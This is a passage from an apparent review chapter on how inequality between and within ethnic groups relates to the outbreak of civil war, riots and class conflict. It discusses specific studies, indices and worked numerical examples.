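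Poor states often have unreliable statistics. Myanmar's map shows hardly any difference between the centre and the periphery, although the real gaps are considerable. Three of the 42 outbreaks took place there, and the method records those rebels as close to the national average, which makes inequality look less important than it probably is. The method also cannot measure gaps between groups that share the same territory, such as Hutus and Tutsis in Rwanda.

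This may be why the effect of economic inequality appeared only in conflicts over territory, such as attempts to secede, and not in conflicts over control of the central government. The map measures groups with their own homeland best, and those groups are also the most able to secede. Cederman and colleagues therefore leave open whether economic gaps contribute to other kinds of war.

Another difficulty is that the formula assumes people judge their position against the rest of their own country. A group at its country's average scores 0 in the 2011 study even if its ethnic kin in a neighbouring country are twice as rich. Chen, Beardsley and Weidmann (2025), in *The grass is always greener on the other side*, point out that many ethnic groups have kin across a border, sometimes in several countries, and examine how comparisons with them affect the risk of war.

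### From groups back to countries

The older studies compared countries, so a critic could say that the group-level results did not contradict them. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, put the rival measures into the same models. They covered 1960 to 2005 and counted 183 outbreaks of civil war, including some with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. For each country, they calculated how far the poorest group was below the national average and the richest group above it.

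The Gini coefficient again had no detectable effect on civil war as a whole, though it had a weak positive effect on non-ethnic wars. The odds of war were higher where the poorest group fell further below the average income. A country like the fully sorted society, where the poorest group has half the average income, had odds about 1.4 times those of a country with no gap. This estimate shrank considerably without the most unequal cases, which were Argentina, Russia and Thailand in some years. The richest group's advantage had no effect, unlike in the 2011 study. Buhaug and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they covered a longer period, included non-ethnic wars or compared countries rather than groups.

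Economic and political inequality were associated with different kinds of war. Countries with a very poor group had more wars over territory. Countries that discriminated against a large group had more ethnic wars over control of the government. The yearly risk of such a war rose from under 0.3 per cent to 1.3 per cent as that group's relative size increased from among the smallest in the data to among the largest.

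Buhaug and colleagues repeated the analysis with Fearon and Laitin's list of major civil wars. The Gini coefficient and ethnic fractionalisation did not predict those wars, but the poorest group's shortfall and political discrimination did. Fearon and Laitin were therefore right about the measures they used. But their wider view, that grievances are too common to tell violent countries from peaceful ones, is harder to maintain if the inequalities likely to cause grievances differ widely between countries and war is more likely where they are greater.

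However, when Buhaug and colleagues combined all the gaps between a country's groups into one index, built like a Gini coefficient, it predicted no type of war. The risk of war seems to depend on whether one group is far behind the rest, and an average over all groups can hide that.

They also fitted two models to data up to 1999, one with the individual measures and one with the group measures, and used each to predict which of 130 countries would have a new civil war in the following decade. New civil wars broke out in 26 of them.

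| Model | Wars correctly forecast | Wars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual measures | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Group measures | 8 | 18 | 9 |

Adding measures of inequality between groups doubled the number of correct forecasts to 8 out of 26, or 31 per cent, but the forecasts still missed most new wars. (The article's text gives 44 per cent, which does not match its table.)

### Wars that make groups unequal

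War can also produce the inequality that appears to explain it. Fighting destroys farms, schools and clinics, usually in particular regions, often ones that were already poor. Governments at war move money from public services to the army, which hurts the groups that depend most on those services.

Dahlum, Nygård and colleagues (2019), in *The Conflict–Inequality Trap*, tested whether conflict widens the gaps between a country's regions, using data on 120 countries from 1989 onwards. They compared the best-off and worst-off regions of each country, mainly by infant mortality. The gaps widened after wars that lasted at least five years and killed at least 1,000 people in battle, but not after shorter and less deadly conflicts. Economic gaps began to narrow only 10 to 15 years after the fighting ended.

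Cederman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing every group that was at war in 1990, the year of the wealth data. The coefficient hardly changed, at 1.72. But if the damage from war lasts 10 years or more, a group whose war ended in 1985 could still have been poor because of it in 1990, and this test would not have removed that group. The models partly correct for this by controlling for how long each group had been at peace. Buhaug and colleagues add that few of the conflicts in their data were large enough to have lasting economic effects, and the results for small conflicts in *The Conflict–Inequality Trap* support this. Reverse causation probably explains some of the association between inequality and war, but not most of it.

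Geography could also cause both a group's poverty and its rebellion. Groups in remote mountains or forests tend to be poor, and the same terrain shelters guerrillas and keeps the police away, as Fearon and Laitin's account of civil war would predict. The main models of the 2011 study do not include terrain or distance from the capital, so geography could inflate the figure for poor groups. It explains rich rebels such as the Slovenes less convincingly, and it would not explain why exclusion from government matters.

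Researchers cannot assign wealth to ethnic groups at random, so they cannot settle the question with an experiment. Hillesund and Østby report that few studies in the field attempt a design that could separate cause from effect. Research on political exclusion also relies almost entirely on the family of expert codings that Cederman and colleagues used, so an error in the codings would recur across studies. The economic evidence comes from more varied sources, and surveys, gridded estimates of economic output and satellite images of lights at night all show a relationship in the same direction.

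### Riots, communal violence and protest

Selway reviewed more than 50 quantitative studies and considers it certain only that economic and political inequality among ethnic groups, measured for whole countries, makes civil war more likely to break out. Every cross-national study of outbreaks that he found supported this. Studies of its effect on how deadly a war becomes gave mixed results, and nobody had studied its effect on how long a war lasts.

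He found no consistent pattern for riots and fighting between communities. All three studies of riots or urban disorder linked them to group inequality, but studies of communal violence contradicted one another. Of eight studies of Indonesia, three found more violence where groups were more unequal, two found less, and two found no significant relationship. The eighth found all three results, depending on what it measured. For example, violence was higher where access to water was more unequal, but lower where malnutrition rates were more unequal. The study suggests that people see water as provided by the government or community, but see malnutrition as a private misfortune.

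Each of the Indonesian studies measured inequality differently. With so many possible measures, a researcher can find some relationship in almost any country. This is a reason to trust the repeated findings on civil war more than any single result on riots.

Selway also doubts that the same explanation should fit both civil wars and riots. A civil war needs an organisation that can recruit and supply fighters for months or years, while a riot may last a day, and most rioters go back to work afterwards.

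Hillesund and Østby's 2026 review is more positive. They describe the evidence as consistent and strong across all the kinds of political violence they cover, including terrorism, riots and coups, although they too report mixed results on whether political exclusion leads to communal violence. Many of the studies they cite appeared after Selway wrote. They base their assessment on the direction of most studies' results, whereas Selway asked for agreement within each type of violence and each way of measuring it. By his standard, the evidence outside civil war is still uneven.

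Inequality between groups predicts peaceful action even less reliably than it predicts violence. Hillesund and Østby (2023), in *Horizontal inequalities, political violence, and nonviolent conflict mobilization*, added 22 new articles on violence to those in earlier reviews and found 20 on nonviolent conflict, such as strikes and demonstrations. They call the link with violent mobilisation robust and the evidence on nonviolent mobilisation inconsistent. This is a problem for the theory because, if inequality makes people angry enough to organise, it should produce protests at least as reliably as wars, since marching is far less dangerous than joining a rebel army.

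One recent result also challenges the theory's economic explanation of violence. In *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence*, Sakstrup and Bartusevičius (2024) found that across 18 African countries, injustice towards a group predicted violence but the group's economic position did not. Cederman and colleagues had measured groups' wealth and power but not their grievances, which they assumed linked wealth and power to war. If the African result holds elsewhere, income gaps will be poor predictors of violence wherever people do not regard them as unjust.

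## When several divisions coincide: measuring overlap and its link to war

Cederman and colleagues gave each ethnic group separate scores for wealth and access to power. Stewart's consistency hypothesis expects conflict to be most likely where the same people lack both. The idea that coinciding divisions are dangerous is older than her theory. In the 1950s and 1960s, Seymour Martin Lipset, David Truman and other scholars debated whether democracy could survive in societies whose divisions overlapped. Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, explains that this debate faded partly because nobody had the data to compare countries. His article provides a measure of overlap and scores for more than 120 countries.

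### Scoring the overlap

The cross-cuttingness index compares a real society with a hypothetical one in which two cleavages have nothing to do with each other. It starts from a survey of n people, arranged in a table with a row for each ethnic group, say, and a column for each religion. Every cell of the table has an observed number of people, O, and an expected number, E, which is how many would be there if ethnicity and religion were independent. If 40 per cent of the sample are in one ethnic group and 20 per cent follow one religion, independence would put 8 per cent of the sample in the cell where they meet. A standard statistic, chi-squared, adds up the differences between the two numbers over all the cells:

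χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

It is 0 when every cell holds exactly the expected number. Its largest possible value is n·m, where m is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller, minus one. Dividing χ² by n·m therefore gives a figure between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the survey or the table. The square root of that figure is Cramér's V, and the index is

1 − √(χ²/(n·m))

so that 1 means full independence and 0 means full overlap.

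Selway illustrates the two extremes with imaginary societies called Jupiter and Saturn. Both have two ethnic groups, Blue and Green, and two religions, Alpha and Beta, and each group and each religion makes up half the population. On Jupiter, half of each ethnic group is Alpha and half is Beta, while on Saturn all the Blues are Alphas and all the Greens are Betas. In a survey of 1,000 people, the expected number in each of the four cells is 250. Jupiter has 250 in each, so χ² is 0 and the index is 1. Saturn has 500 Blue Alphas, 500 Green Betas and nobody in the other two cells. Each cell differs from its expected number by 250 and adds 250²/250, or 250, to χ², for a total of 1,000. Since n·m is also 1,000, the index is 0.

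Counting the combined groups would give the wrong impression. Fractionalisation, the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups, is 0.75 on Jupiter, which has four combined groups, and 0.5 on Saturn. Using fractionalisation to judge danger would therefore make Jupiter look riskier, although Jupiter's divisions cut across each other.

The partly sorted arrangement of the hundred people who earn 10 or 30 is a case in between, with 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B poor. The observed numbers are 40, 10, 10 and 40, and the expected number is 25 in every cell. Each cell differs from the expected number by 15 and contributes 225/25, or 9, so χ² is 36. The index is 1 minus the square root of 36/100, or 0.4. When the groups are of equal size and half the population is poor, as here, the index equals 1 minus the difference between the two groups' poverty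 rates.

Real countries have more categories. In a 1996 survey of 1,088 people in Switzerland, German speakers were more often Protestant than Catholic (297 to 209), while French speakers were more often Catholic than Protestant (200 to 135). Almost all Italian speakers were Catholic (185 out of 188). With five language categories and seven religious ones, m is 4 and χ² is 381.2, so the index is 1 − √(381.2/(1,088 × 4)), or 0.704.

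That score depends heavily on the choice of categories. Selway keeps every category in a survey, even if it contains only one person. The Swiss sample has three Muslims, three Orthodox Christians and one Hindu in its "other" language category. These seven people account for 44 per cent of χ², because the expected numbers in their cells are far below one. If the table includes only Protestants and Catholics who speak German, French or Italian, χ² falls by half, but m falls from 4 to 1, so the index drops to 0.57. Selway publishes the underlying tables so that other researchers can choose their own categories.

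A difference of that size matters because the regional averages for ethnicity and religion are fairly close. They range from 0.61 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet bloc to 0.90 in Latin America and the Caribbean, where Catholicism is strong across ethnic groups. Israel, where nearly all Arabic speakers are Muslim and nearly all Hebrew speakers are Jewish, has the lowest country score, 0.05. Peru and Guatemala had civil wars despite Latin America's high score, but comparing ethnicity with religion does not measure inequality between indigenous people and others.

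### How overlap differs from inequality

Selway also calculates the index for ethnicity and income, and he treats a low score as a sign of horizontal inequality. Low scores and large gaps between group averages often occur together, but the index depends only on how many members of each group are poor or rich, while the gap also depends on how poor or rich they are.

| Arrangement | Poor earn | Rich earn | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Index |
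|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly sorted | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Partly sorted | 10 | 90 | 26 | 74 | 48 | 0.4 |
| Fully sorted | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Fully sorted | 29 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

When the rich become three times richer, the gap in the partly sorted society grows from 12 to 48, and group A's score on Cederman and colleagues' measure rises from 0.13 to 0.43. The index stays at 0.4 because nobody has moved between income classes. The last row shows the reverse case, where income and ethnicity coincide completely but hardly anyone would notice the difference in income.

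Selway's surveys mostly asked people to place themselves in one of ten income brackets, each meant to cover a tenth of the population. Like the two classes in the table, these brackets don't capture the size of income differences, since a top tenth that triples its income is still the top tenth. The order of the brackets also doesn't affect the index. If one group filled the odd-numbered brackets and another the even-numbered ones, the index would be 0 even though the groups were almost equally well off.

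Whether the size of the gap between groups or the overlap between divisions matters more depends on how inequality leads to war. If people fight because they resent how much more others have, the size of the gap should matter. If the main obstacle to rebellion is organisation, overlap may matter more, because when all the poor belong to the same group, they already share a language, customs and networks.

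### Civil war where ethnicity crosses other lines

Gubler and Selway (2012) take the second view in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*. They ask how far ethnicity overlaps with socioeconomic class, geographic region and religion, and they emphasise the difficulties a rebel leader faces where ethnicity does not overlap with them.

A leader who calls for a separate state for group A needs its members to identify mainly as members of A. If they are spread across classes, regions and religions, many will have competing interests and loyalties. Leaders also need social control, the ability to reward those who help and punish those who refuse or inform, which is easier in a community that lives and worships together. Communication matters too, since appeals and instructions are harder to spread when the group's members are scattered among other people. These arguments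 help with the collective-action problem because they concern how leaders get people to take part, as well as why people might be angry.

Gubler and Selway found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. If a society with strong overlap had a 2.4 per cent chance of a new civil war in a given year, a twelvefold reduction would lower it to 0.2 per cent. According to Selway's 2017 review, the study covered 102 countries and used three lists of conflicts. Overlap between ethnicity and income was associated with more civil war, especially where ethnic groups also lived in their own regions and had their own religions.

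The twelvefold figure compares societies near opposite ends of the range. Most countries score above 0.5 for language and religion, so few have strong overlap on that pair, and even fewer can combine it with strong overlap on class and region. The index also measures only two cleavages at a time. If 80 per cent of group A are poor and 80 per cent live in the north, the share who are both could be from 60 to 80 per cent, and separate scores for class and region cannot show where in that range it falls.

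In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, Selway found that the overlap between ethnicity and religion helped to predict civil war once he allowed its effect to vary with ethnic fractionalisation. This makes sense, because where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, the religions of the few others can hardly matter. Fractionalisation on its own was not statistically significant in his models or in Fearon and Laitin's. Fearon and Laitin's null result may therefore come from pooling diverse countries whose ethnic groups share a religion with diverse countries whose groups do not.

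Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used surveys in 76 countries to examine how far ethnic groups differ in their norms, values and attitudes. Ethnicity predicted people's values to some extent, but most disagreement was between members of the same group. Even so, civil conflict was more likely where ethnicity and values overlapped more. Richer countries had less of this overlap, and they also have fewer civil wars for other reasons, so part of the association between overlap and conflict could reflect poverty.

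### Riots

Cross-cutting cleavages do not seem to prevent every kind of violence. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016) argue in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence* that such cleavages should often make riots more frequent and larger. They studied violence between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia after President Suharto fell in 1998. The risk of communal violence was especially high in crowded cities where ethnicity and income cut across each other and residents did not know one another.

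This is compatible with the findings on civil war, because cross-cutting cleavages hinder rioters less than rebel leaders, and mixing also puts members of rival groups in the same streets. But it means that mixing groups can reduce the risk of civil war while increasing the risk of riots. In a cross-country study that Selway describes in his review, he and Gubler found that greater inequality between ethnic groups went with more riots in countries without a dominant ethnic majority and fewer riots in countries with one.

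### What the surveys miss

Selway took his scores from opinion surveys, and survey firms avoid war zones. His dataset covers all 25 countries of Western Europe but only 20 of the 46 in sub-Saharan Africa. It includes 37 of the 61 countries where at least one civil or ethnic war broke out between 1946 and 2008, and 70 of the 99 outbreaks. The missing wars could change the result in either direction. In the African countries that do have data, ethnicity and religion cut across each other more than the world average, at 0.80. If the missing African countries are similar, the data leave out some wars in fairly cross-cut societies and make the protective effect of cross-cutting look stronger than it is.

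Many of the surveys date from the 1990s and 2000s, after many of the wars in the analysis. Selway found that a country's scores changed little from one survey to the next, which suggests that a society's structure is stable in ordinary times. It may be less stable during a war, when people flee mixed districts and leave each region to a single group. War could therefore have caused some of the overlap in the data.

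A national score can also be misleading, because groups that never rebelled may account for most of a country's overlap. Selway acknowledges this and considers data on individual groups better in such cases. The index also doesn't measure whether people care about the cleavages it compares. It gives all cleavages equal weight and assumes that each person belongs to just one group within each cleavage. Selway doubts that the score means anything in countries such as Malaysia, where ethnicity and religion are almost inseparable. People there may experience the two as a single division, although the index treats them as separate.

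### Adding risks or multiplying them

Cleavages are called "reinforcing" when they coincide, whether or not each makes the others more dangerous. A group that is both poor and excluded might simply face the risk that comes with poverty plus the risk that comes with exclusion. Or exclusion might make poverty more likely to lead to conflict, because people can no longer hope that the government will help them.

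To test whether the effect of one variable grows with another, researchers usually add an interaction term, the product of the two variables, to the model. A clearly positive coefficient on this term indicates that it does. Cederman and colleagues ran this test for economic inequality and political exclusion and found no significant interaction, so they describe the two effects as additive.

The model's effects are "additive" on the logarithm of the odds, which means that they multiply the odds themselves. Suppose a group with average wealth and a share of power has a 1 per cent chance of conflict in a year. By the model's estimates, having half the average income raises this to 2.3 per cent, and exclusion from power alone raises it to 3.1 per cent. A group with both disadvantages would have a 6.9 per cent chance, compared with 4.4 per cent if the two increases were simply added together.

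This type of model therefore includes a multiplying effect even without an interaction term. The test showed no clear sign that the combined risk differs from about 6.9 per cent. It did not compare 6.9 with 4.4 per cent, and with only 42 outbreaks it would have been difficult to tell which fits the facts better.

The interaction term also did not quite test Stewart's hypothesis. The squared measure of inequality gives high scores to both rich and poor groups, so the term did not separate excluded groups that were poor from excluded groups that were rich. Stewart expects exclusion to be especially dangerous when combined with poverty, and less so when combined with wealth. If she is right, the two effects could partly cancel out.

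The contrary result comes from an earlier working paper, *Horizontal Inequalities, Political Environment and Civil Conflict* (Østby 2006), which tested Langer's argument that the combination of excluded leaders and deprived followers is especially likely to lead to violence. Østby compared household possessions in each country's capital region with those in the rest of the country, and scored the gap from 0 to 1. To measure political exclusion, she weighted expert ratings of discrimination against each minority, from 0 to 4, by the minority's share of the population and added them up. The totals ranged from 0, for Tanzania in several years, to 3.56, for Rwanda in 1994.

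Exclusion had no detectable effect of its own, but its interaction with the gap in possessions was strong, with a coefficient of 3.50. For each 0.1 rise in a country's gap score, each additional point of exclusion multiplies the odds of conflict by a further 1.4. When exclusion and the gap are both at their highest, the estimated yearly risk of conflict is close to 24 per cent. Østby points out that very few observations come near that combination. One example is Burundi in the 1990s.

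When she measured the regional gap by years of schooling instead of possessions, the interaction was still positive but no longer significant. The models covered 41 countries and only 24 outbreaks, and she calls the measure of exclusion rather crude.

Other interactions in the same paper are harder to reconcile with the one on exclusion. Gaps in schooling were more dangerous in democracies than in autocracies. When the gap was very large, the yearly risk of conflict was about 14 per cent in a democracy and 7 per cent in an autocracy. When it was small, democracies were the safest countries. Gaps in schooling also seemed more dangerous under more inclusive electoral systems. Østby suggests that people have more opportunity to organise in a democracy, and are more frustrated when inclusive institutions fail to narrow the gap. This is plausible, but it leaves inequality appearing more dangerous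 both where the rules are more inclusive and where there is more exclusion in practice, each for a different measure of inequality. With so many combinations tested and so few wars, some of the results may be due to chance.

The two studies also test different things. Cederman and colleagues recorded whether the same ethnic group was both unequal and excluded. Østby recorded whether a country had both a large regional gap and an excluded minority. The minority did not have to live in the poorer region, so her data do not show whether the two cleavages coincided for a particular group.

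If Cederman and colleagues are right, giving an excluded group a share of power divides its odds of conflict by about 3.2, whether or not the group is poor. Disadvantages then "reinforce" each other only in the sense that the same people have several of them. If Østby's interaction is real, ending exclusion would also make the remaining economic gap less dangerous, so the disadvantages would reinforce each other in a stronger sense. The weaker sense has better support, because the stronger one depends on one of Østby's two measures of inequality and a few extreme cases.

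The twelvefold difference that Gubler and Selway found could arise without any factor affecting the others, since three separate factors that each multiplied the risk by 2.3 would together multiply it by about twelve. Their finding that income overlap matters more where region and religion also coincide is better evidence for the stronger sense, though it relies on surveys with the same gaps.

The more completely the divisions in a society coincide, the harder it is to tell which of them matters. Selway cites three studies of Nepal's civil war, which measured inequality by household spending, human development and education. All three found more violence where inequality was greater. Each form of inequality may have contributed separately, or the war may have resulted from their combination. Every Blue on Saturn is an Alpha, so a survey of Saturn alone could not separate the effect of ethnicity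 from that of religion.

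## Inequality inside groups and which dividing line prevails

Where ethnicity and religion coincide completely, as on Saturn, a conflict between believers is also a conflict between ethnic groups. Most societies have several lines that people could fight along, so whether conflict breaks out is a separate question from whether it sets ethnic groups, classes or some other groups against each other. Most of the civil war research described so far is about outbreaks, for groups that researchers had chosen in advance. *Identities in Conflict* (Genicot and Ray, 2024) reviews work on which line people fight along, a topic economists call the salience of a division. Inequality inside groups may affect both whether conflict breaks out and which line it follows, but the gap between group averages leaves it out. Inequality among humans and among AI systems could therefore matter for the human/AI line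 too.

### Ethnic war or class war

Everyone belongs to both an ethnic group and a class, and may feel more loyal to one than the other. Siroky and Hechter (2016), in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, argue that the pattern of inequality determines which loyalty prevails. If ethnic groups differ greatly in wealth and each is fairly equal inside, the members of a group share an economic position as well as a culture, and conflict should follow ethnic lines. If the groups are about equally rich but each contains both rich and poor, conflict should follow class lines, because poor people have more in common economically with the poor of other groups than with the rich of their own. In the table of a hundred incomes, the fully sorted society should be prone to ethnic conflict and the evenly mixed one to class conflict.

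Siroky and Hechter tested this with data from more than 100 countries on ethnic wars, class conflicts and cross-cutting cleavages (the property that the cross-cuttingness index measures). The results supported the theory, but they concern the type of war, so they do not show that a country with very unequal ethnic groups is safer than one with equal groups. They also depend on how researchers classify wars like Peru's, which could count as either ethnic or class conflict.

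Stewart argued in 2000 that inequality inside an ethnic group causes resentment and makes it harder for the group to act together. If so, internal inequality would also make ethnic wars less likely to start.

### Rich members pay, poor members fight

The economists Esteban and Ray (2011), in *A Model of Ethnic Conflict*, take nearly the opposite view. They agree that a group is more likely to fight when its members are equally radical, but they think income differences within the group can help it fight. Conflict takes both money and people, and a group with rich and poor members can supply both.

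They built an earlier model, in 2008, to study when people fight along ethnic lines and when along class lines. It leaves out horizontal inequality by giving both ethnic groups the same mix of rich and poor. The government has one budget for matters that divide the classes, such as whether to fund primary schools or universities, and another for matters that divide the ethnic groups, such as religious festivals and reserved jobs. The poor can unite across ethnic lines to fight the rich for the class budget, or the rich and poor of one ethnic group can unite to fight the other group for the ethnic budget, but nobody can take part in both fights.

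Each side hires activists, and its share of the disputed budget equals its share of all the activists. Esteban and Ray work backwards, first calculating how much each side would spend in a fight and then asking who would want to start one. People who pay for activists stop hiring when one more would cost them as much as he would win for them. If their side wins a share s and they bear the whole cost, that cost is worth s(1 − s) of the budget to them, which leaves

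s − s(1 − s) = s²

Members who pay nothing keep the full s.

Esteban and Ray used rough figures for India. About 70 per cent of people had below-average incomes and earned about a fifth as much as the rest, and the ethnic majority made up about 85 per cent of the population. The table applies the model to these figures, assuming that the two budgets are equally valuable, that each side gets half of each budget in peacetime, and that a given sum matters five times as much to a poor person as to a rich one.

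| Conflict | Group | Share in peace | Share won | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Poor | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| Class | Rich | 50% | 68% | 46% |
| Ethnic | Poor members of the majority | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Ethnic | Rich members of the majority | 50% | 85% | 72% |

In a class war, the poor outnumber the rich but can't afford as many activists. The rich win more than half the budget, but the cost leaves them slightly worse off than in peacetime, so neither class wants to start a class war. In an ethnic war, the two groups are equally rich, so each hires activists in proportion to its size. The rich members of the majority pay for all of the majority's activists, and both they and the poor members end up better off.

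The rich may fund an ethnic war even when they would prefer peace. Suppose the ethnic majority is only 60 per cent of the population and the poor get just 5 per cent of the class budget. A class war would give the poor 10 per cent after costs and cut the share of the rich from 95 to 46 per cent. An ethnic war would cut the share of the ethnic budget held by the majority's rich members from 50 to 36 per cent, a much smaller loss, and leave its poor members with 60 per cent. This gives the rich a reason to propose an ethnic alliance that the poor have reason to accept.

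The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If 80 per cent of people are poor, 80 per cent belong to the majority and the rich pay the whole cost, the poor still prefer ethnic to class conflict as long as the ethnic budget is worth about half as much as the class budget. But the model assumes that each class has a leader who can make its members contribute, which removes the collective-action problem, and that the government cannot prevent conflict by changing the shares. Under the conditions that Esteban and Ray consider reasonable, class war never happens in the model, though they accept that it happens in reality. The Maoist war in Nepal is an example. According to research by Kristine Eck, the Maoists spent up to a year before the war sending teams into villages to explain their aims and the need for armed force, so persuasion can apparently replace some of the money that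 the model relies on.

Genicot and Ray give another reason why economic hardship may set ethnic groups against each other. A class movement that won would need control of the state to carry out land reform or raise taxes on the rich. Excluding competitors for the same jobs, land or government quotas is often easier, and those competitors are usually people in a similar economic position. Two workers in the same industry could be rivals or allies, and a difference of religion or ethnicity is a simple basis for deciding which.

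### Survey incomes and lights at night

Huber and Mayoral (2019) tested the idea that inequality within ethnic groups makes their conflicts more violent, because the poor lose little by fighting and the rich can easily afford to pay them. They used surveys of individuals to measure inequality within each group. Their earlier working paper, *Inequality, Ethnicity and Civil Conflict*, drew on more than 200 such surveys in 89 countries. In the 2019 article, they report strong evidence that conflicts are more severe where inequality within groups is higher.

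Esteban and Mayoral review these results in a handbook chapter, *Social divisions and Conflict*. They report that a higher Gini coefficient within a group was firmly linked to the intensity of civil war and to whether a war was under way, but less firmly to whether a new one broke out. They suggest this is because a group that could fight a very destructive war may frighten the government into negotiating, so internal inequality could prevent some wars and make others worse.

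They give Rwanda as an example. Drought, falling coffee prices and civil war had increased inequality among the Hutu before the 1994 genocide. Elites then urged Hutus to kill Tutsis and promised them the victims' property, and the campaign appealed most to the unemployed and criminal gang members. But such a campaign depends more on poverty than on inequality, and a single case cannot separate their effects.

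Weidmann, a co-author of Cederman's 2011 study, and Patrick Kuhn examined outbreaks of conflict in *Unequal We Fight* (2015). Because surveys cover few groups well, they used satellite images of lights at night to measure inequality within groups. They divided each group's territory into squares about 10 kilometres wide, calculated the light per person in each square in 1992, and computed a Gini coefficient across the squares. They left out urban areas, where the method is least reliable. The sample covered groups with little or no share of national power between 1993 and 2010, a total of 7,286 group-years.

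Outbreaks of conflict were more common among groups with more internal inequality. Kuhn and Weidmann report that a group's predicted yearly risk of conflict rises about eightfold, from 0.18 to 1.5 per cent, between the 5th and 95th percentiles of inequality (Gini coefficients of 0.32 and 0.98). However, their estimated coefficient for inequality, 2.08, implies that the odds rise only about fourfold over that range. An eightfold rise would require the Gini coefficient to go from 0 to 1. When they compared groups only with others in the same country, the estimate fell to 1.50, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 between the same two percentiles.

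The hypothesis was that internal inequality would matter only where a group also had a motive to fight, such as exclusion from power. The estimated effect on war was clear among excluded groups and close to zero among groups with some share of power. But neither the interaction between internal inequality and exclusion nor the interaction between internal inequality and the economic gap between groups was statistically significant, and the second was slightly negative. The data therefore support a link between internal inequality and war better than they support the claim that the link depends on a motive.

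Light is also a rough guide to income. Among 251 African groups, the correlation between the light-based Gini coefficient and one based on household possessions was 0.42, or 0.46 without urban areas. The method treats everyone in a square as equally rich, so it misses inequality between neighbours. A Gini coefficient of 0.98 means that nearly all of a group's light is in a few squares. This could occur in a poor, remote countryside with one lit town as well as in a society with a wealthy elite, so some of the apparent effect of inequality could be an effect of remoteness.

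Kuhn and Weidmann illustrate their argument with Côte d'Ivoire. They describe the Baoulé and the northern groups as equally wealthy on average, with little political power under Gbagbo. Most Baoulé were farmers with their own cocoa land, whereas many northerners were herders or seasonal labourers, and the northerners rebelled in 2002. Langer's figures make this a weaker example, because relative to population, the Baoulé held about twice as many government posts as the northerners in August 2002. Political exclusion could therefore explain why the northerners rebelled and the Baoulé did not, even if inequality inside the groups had no effect.

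Better evidence that poverty helps armed groups recruit comes from Burundi's civil war, which Kuhn and Weidmann also discuss. In a survey of 350 civilians and former combatants, about three quarters of the combatants had joined freely, and most had expected some payment. Another study found more recruitment in villages where the rains had failed. These findings support one half of Esteban and Ray's argument, that the poor are cheaper to recruit, but they do not show that rich members of the same ethnic group paid for the war.

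The two sets of results also differ on inequality between groups. Huber and Mayoral found no robust link between it and the outbreak of civil war. Kuhn and Weidmann did find a link, which changed little when they accounted for inequality within groups, but their estimate is small. A group with half the average income had odds of conflict about 1.3 times those of a group at the average, compared with 2.3 times in the main model of the 2011 study. Exclusion from power multiplied the odds by 3.8.

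### The same gap with more inequality inside

Suppose group A again has an average income of 14 and group B an average of 26, with fifty people in each. Each group is split evenly between a poorer and a richer class. Across the table, the group averages stay fixed while the gap between the classes widens.

| Inequality inside groups | A's poorer half | A's richer half | B's poorer half | B's richer half | Gap between averages | Gini in A | Gini, all 100 |
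|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 15 | 25 | 27 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 8 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| High | 2 | 26 | 14 | 38 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Cederman and colleagues' measure gives A a score of 0.13 in all three societies, so on their account the economic risk of ethnic war is the same in each.

Siroky and Hechter's theory predicts a shift from ethnic towards class conflict. In the first society, everyone in A is much poorer than everyone in B, and the incomes of the two classes within each group differ by only 2. In the last, they differ by 24, twice the gap between the groups. A's richer half earns more than B's poorer half, so it would no longer make sense to appeal to all members of A as the poor.

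On Esteban and Ray's reasoning, A becomes better able to fight as a group. In the first society, a richer member who wanted to replace a poorer member's income while the poorer member fought would have to give up 13 out of 15. In the last, it would cost 2 out of 26. The cost would also fall for B's members, but by less, from 25 out of 27 to 14 out of 38. Huber and Mayoral's results suggest that an ethnic war would be more severe in the last society, and Kuhn and Weidmann's suggest that one would also be more likely to start. If a Gini coefficient for light were equivalent to one for income, Kuhn and Weidmann's coefficient would make A's odds of conflict about 2.3 times as high as in the first society.

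These predictions are partly compatible. Suppose that greater inequality inside groups raised the yearly risk of an ethnic war from 1 to 2 per cent and the risk of a class war from 0.5 to 4 per cent. Kuhn and Weidmann, who studied only conflicts fought on behalf of ethnic groups, would find that internal inequality made ethnic war more likely. Siroky and Hechter, who compared types of conflict, would find that it shifted conflict towards class war. Huber and Mayoral's main result concerns severity and would contradict neither finding.

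The theories contradict each other on whether internal inequality, on balance, weakens an ethnic group's ability to act together, as Stewart argued, or strengthens it, as Esteban and Ray argued. Kuhn and Weidmann's results favour Esteban and Ray, although night-time lights data cannot show whether rich members funded the conflict.

The other contradiction concerns societies where ethnic groups are equally rich on average but very unequal internally. Siroky and Hechter expect any conflict there to follow class lines, while Esteban and Ray's 2008 model predicts ethnic conflict or peace. Esteban and Mayoral cite a count in which more than half of civil conflicts since 1945 have been ethnic or religious, but it combines societies with large and small gaps between groups. Siroky and Hechter's comparison of more than 100 countries is more relevant and supports their prediction. To choose between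 the two explanations more confidently, researchers would need to compare ethnic and class wars in societies with little inequality between groups and find out who paid for the fighting.

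## How inequality becomes grievance and why it often stays peaceful

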